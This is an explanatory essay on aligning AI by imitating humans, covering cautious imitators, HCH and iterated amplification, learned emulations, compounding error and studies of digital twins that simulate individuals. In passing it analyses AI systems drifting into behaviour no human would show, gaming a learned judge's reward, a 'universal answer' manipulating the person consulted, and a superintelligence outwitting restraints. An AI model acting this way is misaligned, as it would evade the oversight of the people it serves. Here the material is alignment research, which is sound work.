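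With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher moved towards silence less reliably. Making a behaviour certain when it starts with a probability of 1 in 22,000 uses about 10 nats, and the researchers doubted that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding to a student with silence. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts and rated the original model better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and the 10-nat teacher 85%. With the same total budget, longer conversations did not make silence less frequent, so a low average penalty per token can make a system seem closer to the original than it is.

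The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can easily push an imitator into simple behaviour that no demonstrator would show. It doesn't test the theorem's most worrying case, in which the simple behaviour is an effective plan to take control. It also involved only six successful training runs, and it used a strict limit instead of the usual per-token penalty, which the researchers had trouble tuning.

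They propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the cautious one. While the true model is in the leading set, the cautious imitator assigns no action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A system within a given KL budget of this imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrator. In the medical example, the doctor would never prescribe the lethal dose, so any chance of the system prescribing it would carry an infinite penalty. The system would sometimes have no acceptable action and would have to ask for help.

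Nobody knows an efficient way to build such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks might approximate the leading set, but they are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic. They would want a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant explanations of the demonstrator's behaviour, which is hard to give because networks trained in the same way are similar.

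## One trusted person given more time to think

A demonstrator who stays available to answer a system's questions can offer only their current judgement. Some researchers would instead choose one trusted person and have a model predict what that person would conclude after centuries of thought, or with help from a huge number of copies of themselves. The prediction could go beyond what the person has worked out so far while still reflecting their judgement.

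### An imaginary person with unlimited time

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turns such a prediction into a goal for an AI. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for finding out what is good instead of a description of what is good. Christiano's procedure has four parts.

1. Developers record a person's brain activity and define H as the simplest model that explains the recordings.
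2. They describe an imaginary environment in which H has an unlimitedly powerful computer and plenty of time.
3. H eventually outputs a number.
4. The AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

H can use the computer to simulate the AI and then choose a number that rewards good behaviour. The AI only has to reason about the result of this impossible calculation, not run it, just as people can be confident that H would give a low number to an AI that tortured someone.

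A commenter in the forum discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation* doubted that the AI could work this out. Suppose the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain recordings, a short code that nobody can turn back into the recordings in practice. The definition would still pick out the same H, who would still disapprove of torture, but the AI couldn't learn about that disapproval from the definition. Christiano hoped that the AI would realise it could watch people or ask them. In a later discussion, he still doubted whether an AI capable of gaining power could reason about such an abstract definition.

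Christiano claimed only that the proposal was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, and he didn't consider it an adequate solution. The AI in it is an optimiser, so even if H is good and would choose a good goal, the AI could do harm before it understands what that goal is. One commenter worried that the AI might use up the universe's resources trying to compute H's answer.

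### One question in a tree of copies

Christiano's later proposal, *Humans Consulting HCH* (first posted in 2016), replaces the unlimited computer with copies of the person. In it, someone called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine, so he can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He thought it was the best precise definition available of a person's "enlightened judgment", though it had plenty of problems.

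Suppose Hugh is an engineer, each copy works for one hour, and the tree stops two levels below the top. A town asks him about an old bridge.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Should the town repair the bridge or replace it? | Replace it and save 2 million |
| Middle | What would repairs cost over 60 years? | 4 × 3 million = 12 million |
| Middle | What would a new bridge cost over 60 years? | 8 million + 2 million = 10 million |
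| Bottom | How long does a major repair last? | 15 years |
| Bottom | What does a major repair cost? | 3 million |
| Bottom | What does a new bridge cost to build? | 8 million |
| Bottom | What would its upkeep cost over 60 years? | 2 million |

Questions go down the tree and answers come back up. The town gets seven hours of work, although no copy works for more than one hour. But the Hugh at the top sees only two totals. If a copy at the bottom wrongly says that a repair lasts 20 years, the repair total falls to 9 million and the advice changes, but the Hugh at the top can't see the mistake that caused it. If each of the seven answers has an independent 5% chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 30%. Hugh could have other copies check the work, but they would have the same blind spots.

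A commenter asked Christiano what a larger tree could do, with ten levels, ten questions per copy and a day of work for each. That would be about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that the tree could get roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity if copies could also pass each other references to stored material, though he said most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. This is a serious difficulty, because each new copy knows only what Hugh knew at the start, however much work the other copies have done.

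### Training on the model's own answers

Nobody can run a billion copies, so Christiano also defined a version in which an algorithm P predicts what the person would say after consulting P's own predictions. Developers train P over several rounds, in a procedure known as iterated amplification. P first learns to predict the person's unaided answers, such as those at the bottom of the table. The person then answers the middle questions with P's help (the amplification step), and P learns to predict these better answers. After another round, P can predict the top answer directly. Developers can't train P on the answers of an ideal HCH because no such tree exists. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of the essay, mentions the same difficulty for a scheme that uses HCH's ratings.

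In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen pointed out that if the real person always acts as the manager, the training data has no recordings of that person doing the lower copies' work, such as making a good spreadsheet for a manager to read. Developers would need to give the person those tasks too.

A deeper problem is that training can settle on different results. In each round, P learns to predict answers that its own earlier answers influenced. Training settles when P's answers lead the person to give those same answers, which is a fixed point, as with the stock price forecast. There may be many fixed points if questions can lead back to themselves. There is only one if every question leads only to simpler ones and the person answers the simplest unaided, because those answers determine all the others.

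A commenter imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes the person into repeating it. Let x be the probability that an answer from P contains such a passage, and suppose the person reads three independent answers before writing their own. The outcome depends on how the person uses these answers.

| When the person repeats the passage | New probability after a round | Fixed points | Result after eight rounds, starting at 0.1% |
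|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever any answer contains it | 1 − (1 − x)³ | 0% and 100% | 99.9% |
| Only when at least two answers contain it | 3x² − 2x³ | 0%, 50% and 100% | Almost 0% |

A person who looks for agreement is safe if few answers are bad when training starts. If more than half contain the passage at that point, it takes over anyway. Christiano accepted the objection, saying that if a bad solution exists, developers have to work to rule it out and can't count on the method to find a good one.

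P's answers also can't be more capable than P, and Christiano suspected that this version would be less capable than P. He thought another version could probably match the underlying algorithm. That version uses reinforcement learning to find answers that the person rates highly after consulting the system. But like other approval-based methods, it can select an answer because the person mistakenly rates it highly. Christiano also expected a more guarded person to make the system safer but less capable.

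His essays on mimicry raise a more basic doubt about copying people. *Against mimicry* gives an example with blocks in which an imitator fails at a task that its developers really want done. Cohen agreed that this could happen if there were too few recordings or the system predicted poorly. But he thought that wanting the system to just solve the task amounted to wishing for a safe general AI, and developers who had one wouldn't need imitation.

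### Learning a copy from brain recordings

Cole Wyeth, an alignment researcher, proposes a closer copy in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025). He starts from the idea of scanning a person's brain and running it as a program. He expects that an ordinary person's emulation would usually care at least a little about the original. Without the technology to scan a brain this way, developers would try to learn the emulation from recordings instead.

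1. They record the person's actions together with detailed measurements of the brain and body.
2. They train a new network to predict each action from these measurements.
3. During training, they give the network older and older brain data. Fresh data might simply reveal a decision the person has just made, whereas older data forces the network to model the thinking that leads to it.
4. They run the finished emulation faster as computing power allows, and use it for work such as alignment research.

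Wyeth insists on training from scratch, so that a failed attempt probably wouldn't start out much smarter than a human. He thinks fine-tuning a large existing model is unlikely to produce an emulation that behaves properly in new situations, and that prompting one is worse. A commenter whose group uses very long prompts to make approximate copies of people reported surprisingly good results, but this didn't change Wyeth's mind. His plan therefore relies on predicting a human but rejects the usual ways of conditioning a language model.

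The brain data is meant to answer an argument by Yudkowsky that predicting a person is harder than being one. Suppose someone picks one of 1,000 words at random. A simulation of that person needs to run only once, but a predictor has to assign each word a 0.1% chance, which could take thousands of simulated runs to estimate. Training might therefore produce something smarter than the person, with no guarantee that it would behave like the person elsewhere. Wyeth considers the argument sound, but he argues that if the brain data makes the next action almost certain, predicting the person is about as easy as simulating them. The older data used later in training leaves more uncertainty about the action, so some of the difficulty may return.

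In a note added to the post, Wyeth says he thinks the biggest obstacle is that the data must screen off the rest of the world. This means that, given the data, more information about the world wouldn't help the network predict the person. For example, if the recordings include every email the person receives, the network only has to predict the replies. If some emails are missing, it also has to predict what other people wrote, so it starts to model the outside world. Preventing this requires a very carefully constructed environment, and Wyeth isn't sure how difficult that would be.

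Unlike Cohen and Hutter, Wyeth doesn't expect imitation learning to be safe by default with very large networks. He also expects that an emulation would drift away from the original person over time unless it kept studying them, and that it would be much less efficient than AI built by more dangerous methods. A commenter asked how a company limited to human emulations could compete with one that redesigned minds for intelligence. Wyeth suggested regulation, or finding ways for emulations to improve themselves safely. He would prefer to pause the more dangerous research while emulations work on the remaining problems.

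### Whether a frozen imitator can keep learning

A person with a century to think would also learn, and Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubts that an imitator could. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, that is trained to imitate another network as it learns the video game Breakout over a million steps. Developers then freeze the transformer's parameters and have it continue the imitation. The other network learns by repeatedly changing its parameters, and the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing its input. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, although an ideal Bayesian predictor with unlimited computing power could do it, because its hypotheses would include the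 other network's learning algorithm.

Byrnes expects the same limit when a model imitates people. A model might imitate a person, Joe, as he is today or after a month of studying a known branch of mathematics, but it could not imitate Joe spending years building a new field. Byrnes suggests testing this by training a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it textbooks on the subject in the prompt. He predicts that it would fail at tricky questions the textbooks don't directly answer, because each concept depends on others the model has never learned, and its parameters do not change as it reads.

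A commenter replied that the model could write notes for itself, each explaining an idea in a way that makes the next idea easier to understand. The model's understanding could then build up without any change to its parameters. Byrnes answered that the notes only make the textbook longer, and the model has to make sense of it all over again for every token it writes. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the test but thought more capable ones might pass, especially after reinforcement learning.

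Byrnes says nobody has run this experiment. A practical version would give the historical models with early training cutoffs texts about a field that developed after their cutoff. But these models are so weak that their failure would be little evidence about stronger ones. Success by a current assistant would not show that pure imitation is enough, because developers also train assistants with reinforcement learning. Until somebody tries the experiment with a strong model trained only to predict, the main support for Byrnes's claim is his argument about how transformers work.

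In an exchange with Wyeth, Byrnes added that solving the learning problem would create a safety problem. He gave the example of a system that learns Pac-Man by imitating players who are kind to the ghosts. If developers then let it keep learning from the game's score, it will soon stop being kind, and they can no longer predict much about its behavior from the players it imitated. An emulation that kept learning by a non-human method could likewise lose the values it had copied.

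Wyeth replied that the system would still learn only by imitation, without a different objective, but with better algorithms that imitate people over longer periods, including how they learn. Its parameters could still change while it ran, as long as training on human behaviour had taught it how to change them. He conceded that this would require a very good continual learning algorithm to begin with. This preserves the safety argument in principle, but the recordings now have to show how a person's mind changes over years as well as what the person does, and those changes are much harder to learn from a limited record.

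They also argued about AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. Byrnes asked whether a model with frozen parameters, trained on AlphaZero's progress up to grandmaster level, could continue that progress far beyond human level. Both thought it could not, but Wyeth believed a future imitation learner could if it also had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero. Byrnes doubted this and thought only algorithms with some objective other than imitation could do so.

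### How mistakes build up over a long run

Byrnes asked why, if Wyeth could build an imitator of Joe that learns as Joe does, developers shouldn't just run a million copies at 100 times human speed. Wyeth replied in part that imitating someone faithfully for 1,000 years may be hard. Nobody has lived that long, so it isn't clear what a faithful imitation would do.

Long runs also have a simpler problem, known as compounding error. If an imitator learns only from recordings of a person, a mistake can lead it into a situation that the person would never have been in. It has no recordings to guide it there, so it is more likely to make another mistake. In the worst case, every later step is also a mistake. If the imitator's error rate is ε per step in the person's own situations, the classical bound on the expected number of mistakes over T steps is T²ε. For an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps,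 the bound is 10 mistakes. If errors didn't compound, the expected number would be only Tε, or 0.1.

Over 1,000 steps, the bound reaches 1,000 mistakes, one for every step, so it guarantees nothing. Without compounding, there would be one mistake. The bound in the core argument grew more slowly because it relied on accuracy in every situation, including those that arise only after a mistake.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the outlook can be better for imitators trained on logarithmic loss, the usual loss in language model pretraining. This loss adds up over all the steps of a recording, so a low total means the imitator is accurate over the whole run. Suppose the person always acts the same way in the same situation, and training reduces the chance that the imitator departs from the person's behaviour at any point in a 100-step run to 0.001.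 Even if every later step is a mistake, the expected number of mistakes is at most 100 × 0.001, or 0.1. Longer runs don't have to require more recordings to reach the same chance of departure, provided that the imitator can represent the person's behaviour and that this behaviour doesn't become more complicated to learn as runs get longer.

These conditions are hard for a human reference to meet. People don't always act the same way, and the guarantee is weaker for a demonstrator who acts partly at random. The theory also assumes recordings of runs like the one the imitator will carry out. No such recordings exist for an imaginary century of thought, and the real person can't step in to correct the imitator, as Cohen's demonstrator can. HCH avoids long runs by giving each copy a short task, but an error in one copy's answer can still mislead all the copies above it.

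### Whether the person would stay safe

Even a perfect prediction of a person is only as safe as that person would be in the predicted circumstances. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai compares human values to machine learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike those in training, and sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar failures. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a comparison of a human to "a really badly designed AI", safe only in the sense that it has passed tests on a narrow range of inputs. No trusted person has been tested with centuries to think or with control over the world.

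Thinking for longer might not help. Dai counts moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter took the opposite view, that reflection leads people astray and instinct stops them. For example, someone's grand theory of society might call for killing a whole class of people, but they feel instinctively that this is wrong. If the commenter is right, giving a person centuries to develop theories would strengthen the more dangerous of the two influences.

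Isolation could also change the person. One commenter on Christiano's 2012 proposal imagined being kidnapped and shut in a box for life to answer a single moral question. After ten years they might be mentally ill, and might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with an unlimited computer would probably begin by creating a pleasant environment and a community to work with. Others answered that such a person might put off the question forever to enjoy the simulated company, and that organising a community without letting anyone's values drift is too hard for one individual. Christiano acknowledged that values might also change because a person with an infinitely powerful computer would realise that their situation was hypothetical. They might then think differently about how much people in hypothetical situations matter.

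Wyeth is less worried about changing values, because people usually approve of how their values have changed. A commenter thought this was mostly because people judge the change by the values they now hold. The commenter could imagine a version of themselves, hundreds of years on, that they would find horrifying. For this proposal, the person's judgement before the change seems more important, because developers choose the person for the values they have now.

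Roger Dearnaley thinks that ordinary selfishness is enough to make a human copy dangerous. In *3. Uploading*, he points out that emulations would not be aligned with humans or with each other, because humans aren't aligned with other humans. In *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, he argues that society can manage this problem at human-level intelligence, because laws and incentives encourage people to cooperate and the police have a good chance of stopping those who break the law. A superintelligence with human motives could outwit the people trying to restrain it, so these methods would fail. As evidence, Dearnaley cites the many autocracies in history, where giving one person almost unchecked power has nearly always ended very badly for everyone except the ruler and their close relatives.

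The comparison with autocrats is a fair warning but probably overstates the risk from a carefully chosen person. Autocrats usually have to fight for power, which favours ruthless people, whereas developers could choose someone with no interest in it. The risk also depends on what the copy does. A predicted engineer who advises a town on its bridge is in a fairly ordinary position, and the town can ignore the advice. Wyeth's emulations, however, might eventually have far more influence than any living person.

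Wyeth's main safeguard is to emulate many people, more than ten once the technology has been well tested and eventually perhaps everyone. If some turn out to be dangerous, he expects the others to band together and enforce rules, as people do now. This requires the emulations to have roughly equal power, which may not last if some run much faster than others. A commenter also feared that people would keep emulations on private servers and abuse them, since the emulations couldn't resist. Wyeth agreed that this calls for a plan but thought it impossible to predict how such a society would develop.

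In the same discussion, Dai said he was scared of people doing terrible things with the resources of whole stars or galaxies. Wyeth considered this a serious challenge, but more a problem of governing an emulation society than of alignment. He suggested choosing the first few groups carefully for their philosophical competence. Dai agreed that careful selection would ease this worry, but expected many people to object that the candidates didn't represent them. For instance, he thought the people chosen this way would include a much higher proportion of atheists than the general population.

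## Simulating real individuals from interviews

Choosing a trusted person carefully only helps if the model then predicts that person and not someone more ordinary. Several research groups have compared simulated individuals with the real ones, but most wanted cheaper surveys or product tests, so they set a looser standard than the safety argument needs. For example, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) discusses digital twins, which are models built from one individual's real responses, and requires only that a twin's behaviour "could have been observed by a similar person". That may be enough for market research, but not for a developer who chose someone for their unusually good judgement, because a similar person might lack that judgement.

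### A thousand interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited a roughly representative sample of 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer spoke to each participant for about two hours. It asked set questions about their lives and opinions, starting with broad ones such as their life story, and added its own follow-up questions. Transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

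To simulate a participant, the researchers put the transcript in a prompt, told the model to imitate that person, and asked it the same questions. They first used GPT-4o and later repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, which produced the results below. They removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, leaving 150. The transcripts still stated the answer to about one question in ten, and the model had enough information to infer the answer to about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

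Simulations based on a participant's interview matched that person's answers to 69.4% of the survey questions. The figure was 60.4% when the prompt contained only demographic details, such as age, race and party, and 72.8% when it contained both the interview and the participant's answers to other survey questions. Personality scores showed a similar pattern. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.73 with demographics, 0.83 with the interview and 0.86 with the interview and survey answers. The participants' own scores two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.95.

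When the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, agreement on the survey fell only to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary reduced it to 68.7%, so the model relied much more on what people had said than on how they said it.

### What the normalised score hides

The participants in this study agreed with their own earlier survey answers 79.5% of the time. A normalised score allows for this inconsistency by dividing the simulation's agreement with a person by the person's agreement with themselves. If a simulation matches someone on 68% of questions, and that person matches their own earlier answers on 80%, the score is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. The first version of the study reported a score of 0.85 on the General Social Survey, according to *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which describes a large later test.

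Most of the 85% score may come from predicting what people in general say, so it doesn't mean that the simulation captures 85% of what there is to know about the person. The table applies the calculation to the newer averages from Park and colleagues. Its last column shows how much each method closes the gap between the score for guessing the most common answer to each question and the participants' own consistency.

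| Method | Agreement | Normalised score | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 0.44 | – |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographic simulation | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Interview simulation | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey simulation | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

A method that can't tell any two people apart already scores 0.75. The interviews add a lot of information about individuals, but raising the score from 0.75 to 0.875 closes half of the gap to 1.

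The score can also exceed 1. Suppose a person answers a question at random, saying yes 80% of the time and no 20% of the time. Two of their answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A simulation that always says yes will agree with them 80% of the time and score 0.80 / 0.68, or about 1.18, while one that reproduces the person's mixture exactly will score 1. A simulation can therefore score higher by being more consistent than the person, but the core safety argument depends on it giving each answer about as often as the person would.

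The score also gives every disagreement the same weight, however serious it is. For example, a doctor might write 100 prescriptions, review the same cases later, and change five of them to an equally good drug. A simulation that matched 95 of the original prescriptions and ordered an overdose in the other five would get a perfect normalised score of 0.95 / 0.95, or 1.

### Digital twins on new questions

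*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for building digital twins of over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and many other topics. In the first test, the twins were 72% accurate on answers the model hadn't seen, or 0.88 after normalisation. But that test didn't compare the twins with simulations given only demographics.

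Peng and colleagues, who include the creators of the dataset, made this comparison by inviting the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies had 164 outcomes, on subjects such as privacy, fairness, politics and hiring by algorithm. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters, and had it answer the new questions as that person. They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the model's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, the model scores 0.83 if it answers 6 when the person answered 5.

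| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over 14 demographic facts, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they helped the model tell people apart, which the correlation measures. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen without a gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4. Demographic simulations might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. The full twins get the order right, but both methods miss each person's answer by one point. The researchers also tried other settings and other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest average correlation they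 found was 0.232.

A correlation this low would defeat much of the purpose of choosing a reference human. Suppose a developer picks someone whose answers are two standard deviations more cautious than average. If the relationship is linear, a correlation of 0.2 means that this person's twin will typically be only 0.4 standard deviations more cautious than the average twin. Twins also varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those of the same model without personal information (0.175 of the scale away) than to those of the people they were meant to copy (0.252 away). The developer would therefore get something close to the model's default behaviour, which might well be safe, but not because of the person chosen.

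Park and colleagues got better results when they repeated part of this analysis. Given both interviews and surveys, their simulations gave the same answer as the person on 73% of survey questions, and the same answer as a simulation with no personal information on 64%. Their newer model may explain some of the difference. The choice of questions probably matters too. The General Social Survey asks about the kinds of attitudes and circumstances that people describe in interviews, while many of the studies by Peng and colleagues put people in unfamiliar situations, which an assistant would often face. Three of the researchers on Park's paper, including Park, also founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it. The team designed the study and collected the data before the company existed but revised the paper afterwards.

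The twins' mistakes were systematic. They were more accepting of algorithms in hiring than the people they simulated, and more inclined to believe that people are fair. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to show perfect knowledge. They were worse at telling people apart when one answer was more socially acceptable. Extra knowledge and socially acceptable answers may be welcome in an assistant, but they are departures from the person the model is supposed to predict.

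One result suggests that the model sometimes recalls research about people in general. People tend to stick with a preselected option, a tendency psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known published experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think the published findings had probably leaked into the model's training text. A simulation can therefore look human on familiar tests but behave differently on the new problems a developer wants to use it for.

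### Saying and doing

The economic games tested whether interviews help predict what people do with real money. Participants decided, for example, how much to share with another person or put into a common pool. Park and colleagues converted each choice to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error of the predictions.

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Average choice in the sample | 0.28 |
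| Demographic simulation | 0.27 |
| Interview simulation | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey simulation | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 0.21 |

Two-hour interviews did not improve the predictions. Participants' own choices were more consistent than the predictions were accurate, so the predictions had room to improve. The simulations' choices were also closer than people's to the one that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what values they express, but not how those values affect their behaviour when there are incentives.

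A developer who wants to predict a trusted person has the same problem. The person may say in the interview that they would never take a bribe or hide a mistake, and the simulation may repeat this. The claim is weak evidence of what the person would do, and even weaker evidence of what the simulation would do if it could act.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports a similar result for laboratory behaviour more generally. It introduces Psych-201, a large collection of transcripts from behavioural experiments. Giving models information about a particular participant did not improve their predictions of individuals. The paper also reports that training a base model to be an assistant consistently makes it match human behaviour less closely, across model families and sizes. This is an argument for predicting people with base models. The digital twins and the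 interview simulations mostly used assistants, whose training could interfere with simulating the person described in the prompt.

Asking a simulated person about their character may not reveal much about how the simulation will act. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gave models personas and compared their self-reports with their behaviour on tasks such as a test of sycophancy. The personas made the self-reports more stable in 75% of model-task combinations. But when the questions and the task came in separate sessions, the personas did not generally make the self-reports better predictors of behaviour.

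### A model trained on human choices

Developers could avoid relying on people's accounts of themselves by conditioning a model on what people have done. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.1 70B on about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each experiment as text and trained the model, which they called Centaur, to predict only the participants' responses. Centaur's reference human is whoever took part in these experiments, and it bases its predictions about a particular participant on that person's earlier choices in the same experiment.

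Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants for testing and scored the models by average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people chose. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a set of specialised psychological models 0.56. This means they gave the participants' actual choices a geometric mean probability of about 64%, 56% and 57% respectively. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, but the effect sizes were small, with a Cohen's d of 0.20 against Llama and 0.18 against the specialised models.

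Centaur also improved on Llama in experiments that weren't in its training data. One was a learning task about magic carpets, similar to a training task about spaceships. Others involved economic games and moral decisions. In a study of logical reasoning, which the training data didn't cover, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama scored 1.92 (lower is better). But a score of 1.65 means Centaur typically gave the participant's answer a probability of only 19%.

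In these tests, the model saw the participant's real earlier choices before predicting the next one. An assistant that replaces someone has to continue from its own choices, so its mistakes can build up. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur this way in three experiments. In one, which involved choosing between two sources of reward, Centaur averaged 54.1 points per run and people averaged 52.8. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, compared Centaur with specialised models at both predicting and generating choices. As their title suggests, they don't consider Centaur ready to stand in for participants.

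Other critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Science (2025) reported complaints that it could recall far too many digits and react superhumanly fast. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered its input to test whether it understood its tasks or relied on superficial statistical cues. They argue that its ability to understand instructions is fundamentally limited. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur moves towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

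Pirolli's objection is about psychological theory, and a developer who only wants accurate predictions could accept it. The doubts about instructions are more serious for that developer. If a model predicts well by following regularities in old experiments, it may go wrong when an instruction changes what a sensible person would do, and an assistant gets new instructions all the time. Peng and colleagues also tried using Centaur to build digital twins, and it did worse than GPT-4.1. They note that the older Llama model or their own formatting may explain the result.

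*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) provides some newer evidence in Centaur's favour. AI agents used 50 experiments with participants simulated by Centaur to develop theories of how people choose between pairs of options. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and report that such theories can generalise to humans. Centaur's choices must therefore contain some real regularities of human choice, but this is still far from showing that it can reproduce one person's decisions.

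### Learning opinions instead of style

Most of the tests so far used fixed options, but an assistant has to write its own answers. In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what particular people would write. They argue that a model fine-tuned to reproduce someone's words learns surface habits more easily than opinions. For example, it might copy a person's frequent use of emojis in a comment that supports a policy the person opposes. In their experiments, models fine-tuned this way copied people's tone well, but their responses were too long and often expressed the opposite opinion.

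Their method trains the model on descriptions of the person's state of mind as well as on responses.

1. The model reads a text, such as a news report, and usually a profile of the person. Another model has written this profile from up to 20 of the person's earlier responses.
2. It describes the person's likely state on one of six dimensions, which are belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and way of communicating. A description might be "empathy towards the victims".
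3. A separate language model acts as a judge. It compares several such descriptions with what the person really wrote and gives each a score.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the model to get higher scores, both for these descriptions and for complete responses.

Once trained, HumanLM reasons about the person's state of mind before it writes. Wu and colleagues tested it on data from 26,000 people, who had written 216,000 responses, including book reviews, comments on the news and emails. A judge scored how well each simulated response matched the points in the real one. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100, compared with 9.5 for the same 8-billion-parameter model without training and 6.5 after ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on the responses alone reached about 10.4. HumanLM improved on the best alternative for each dataset by an average of 16%, which was only a few points because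 the scores were so low.

In a further test, 111 people wrote a response to a Reddit post and then rated three simulated versions of it. They rated HumanLM's version the most similar to their own 41.4% of the time, against 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models, and gave it an average of 6.5 out of 10. These ratings are more favourable than the automatic scores might suggest. Those low scores are hard to interpret without a retest like the one by Park and colleagues, because people wouldn't write the same comment twice either.

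The poor result for ordinary fine-tuning matters because training a model on someone's writing is an obvious way to condition it on them. This may be less of a problem for larger models. HumanLM's remedy is to train the model to maximise a judge's score. As with other learned rewards, the model could learn to produce outputs that the judge wrongly scores as a match. Wu and colleagues reduced this concern by using a different judge for testing, and HumanLM also came first with a third judge on the political data. But the method is no longer pure prediction, so the safety argument for predictors doesn't automatically apply to it.

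### From survey answers to judgement

High fidelity on survey questions is only indirect evidence of fidelity on the decisions that matter to a developer who chooses a trusted person to simulate. In those decisions, the facts are incomplete, the options aren't listed, and a mistake could hurt someone. A survey question usually offers a few answers to something the person has already considered, and little depends on the reply. Two people can have the same politics and personality scores while one is much better at noticing that a plan is dangerous.

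The closest evidence on moral judgement comes from HumanLM and Centaur. HumanLM scored 25.6 on a dataset of Reddit users' opinions about other people's family conflicts and life decisions, its best result on any of its six datasets. Centaur predicted choices in a moral decision experiment better than models without its training. But in both cases, people were judging dilemmas that didn't affect them. The economic games give a reason to doubt that such predictions would hold when people bear the consequences of their choices.

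There is less evidence on professional judgement. *Personality Structured Interview for Large Language Model Simulation in Personality Research* (2025) reports that interviews with 32 open-ended questions helped simulations predict helpful and counterproductive behaviour at work. That concerns a person's general conduct more than the quality of their decisions. HumanLM scored only 6.7 on its email dataset, which comes from the energy company Enron and includes negotiations over business decisions. Neither test measures whether a simulated expert would reach the real expert's conclusion on a difficult case.

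HumanLM did about as badly, scoring 6.1, when it predicted what users would say next in conversations with an AI assistant. It had no profile of the user. The conversations had 5 to 10 turns, which is far too short to show whether a simulation stays faithful to a real person over weeks of work.

In a more direct test, a trusted person would decide new cases from their own field without seeing the model's answers, then decide the same cases again later. Researchers could compare the simulation with both sets of decisions and with an ordinary assistant given no information about the person. They would also need to record how serious each disagreement was, since the normalised score doesn't measure this.

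Park and colleagues suggest adding records of observed behaviour to the interviews. They cite earlier work in which a model accurately predicted a person's later behaviour from records of their everyday computer use. Such records might help predict routine decisions, but the decisions that matter most for safety are rare. Someone who has never had the chance to abuse a powerful position will have left no record of how they would use it.

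## Simulating a sample of the public or a chosen panel

A developer could have the model predict the answers of a group, such as a cross-section of the public or a panel of doctors, instead of those of one trusted person. A group is in one way easier to predict than an individual, because errors can cancel out. If the model swaps two voters' opposing votes, it gets both voters wrong but the total right. But the members of a group disagree, so the developer needs a rule for combining their predicted answers into one. The developer also has to decide who belongs to the group.

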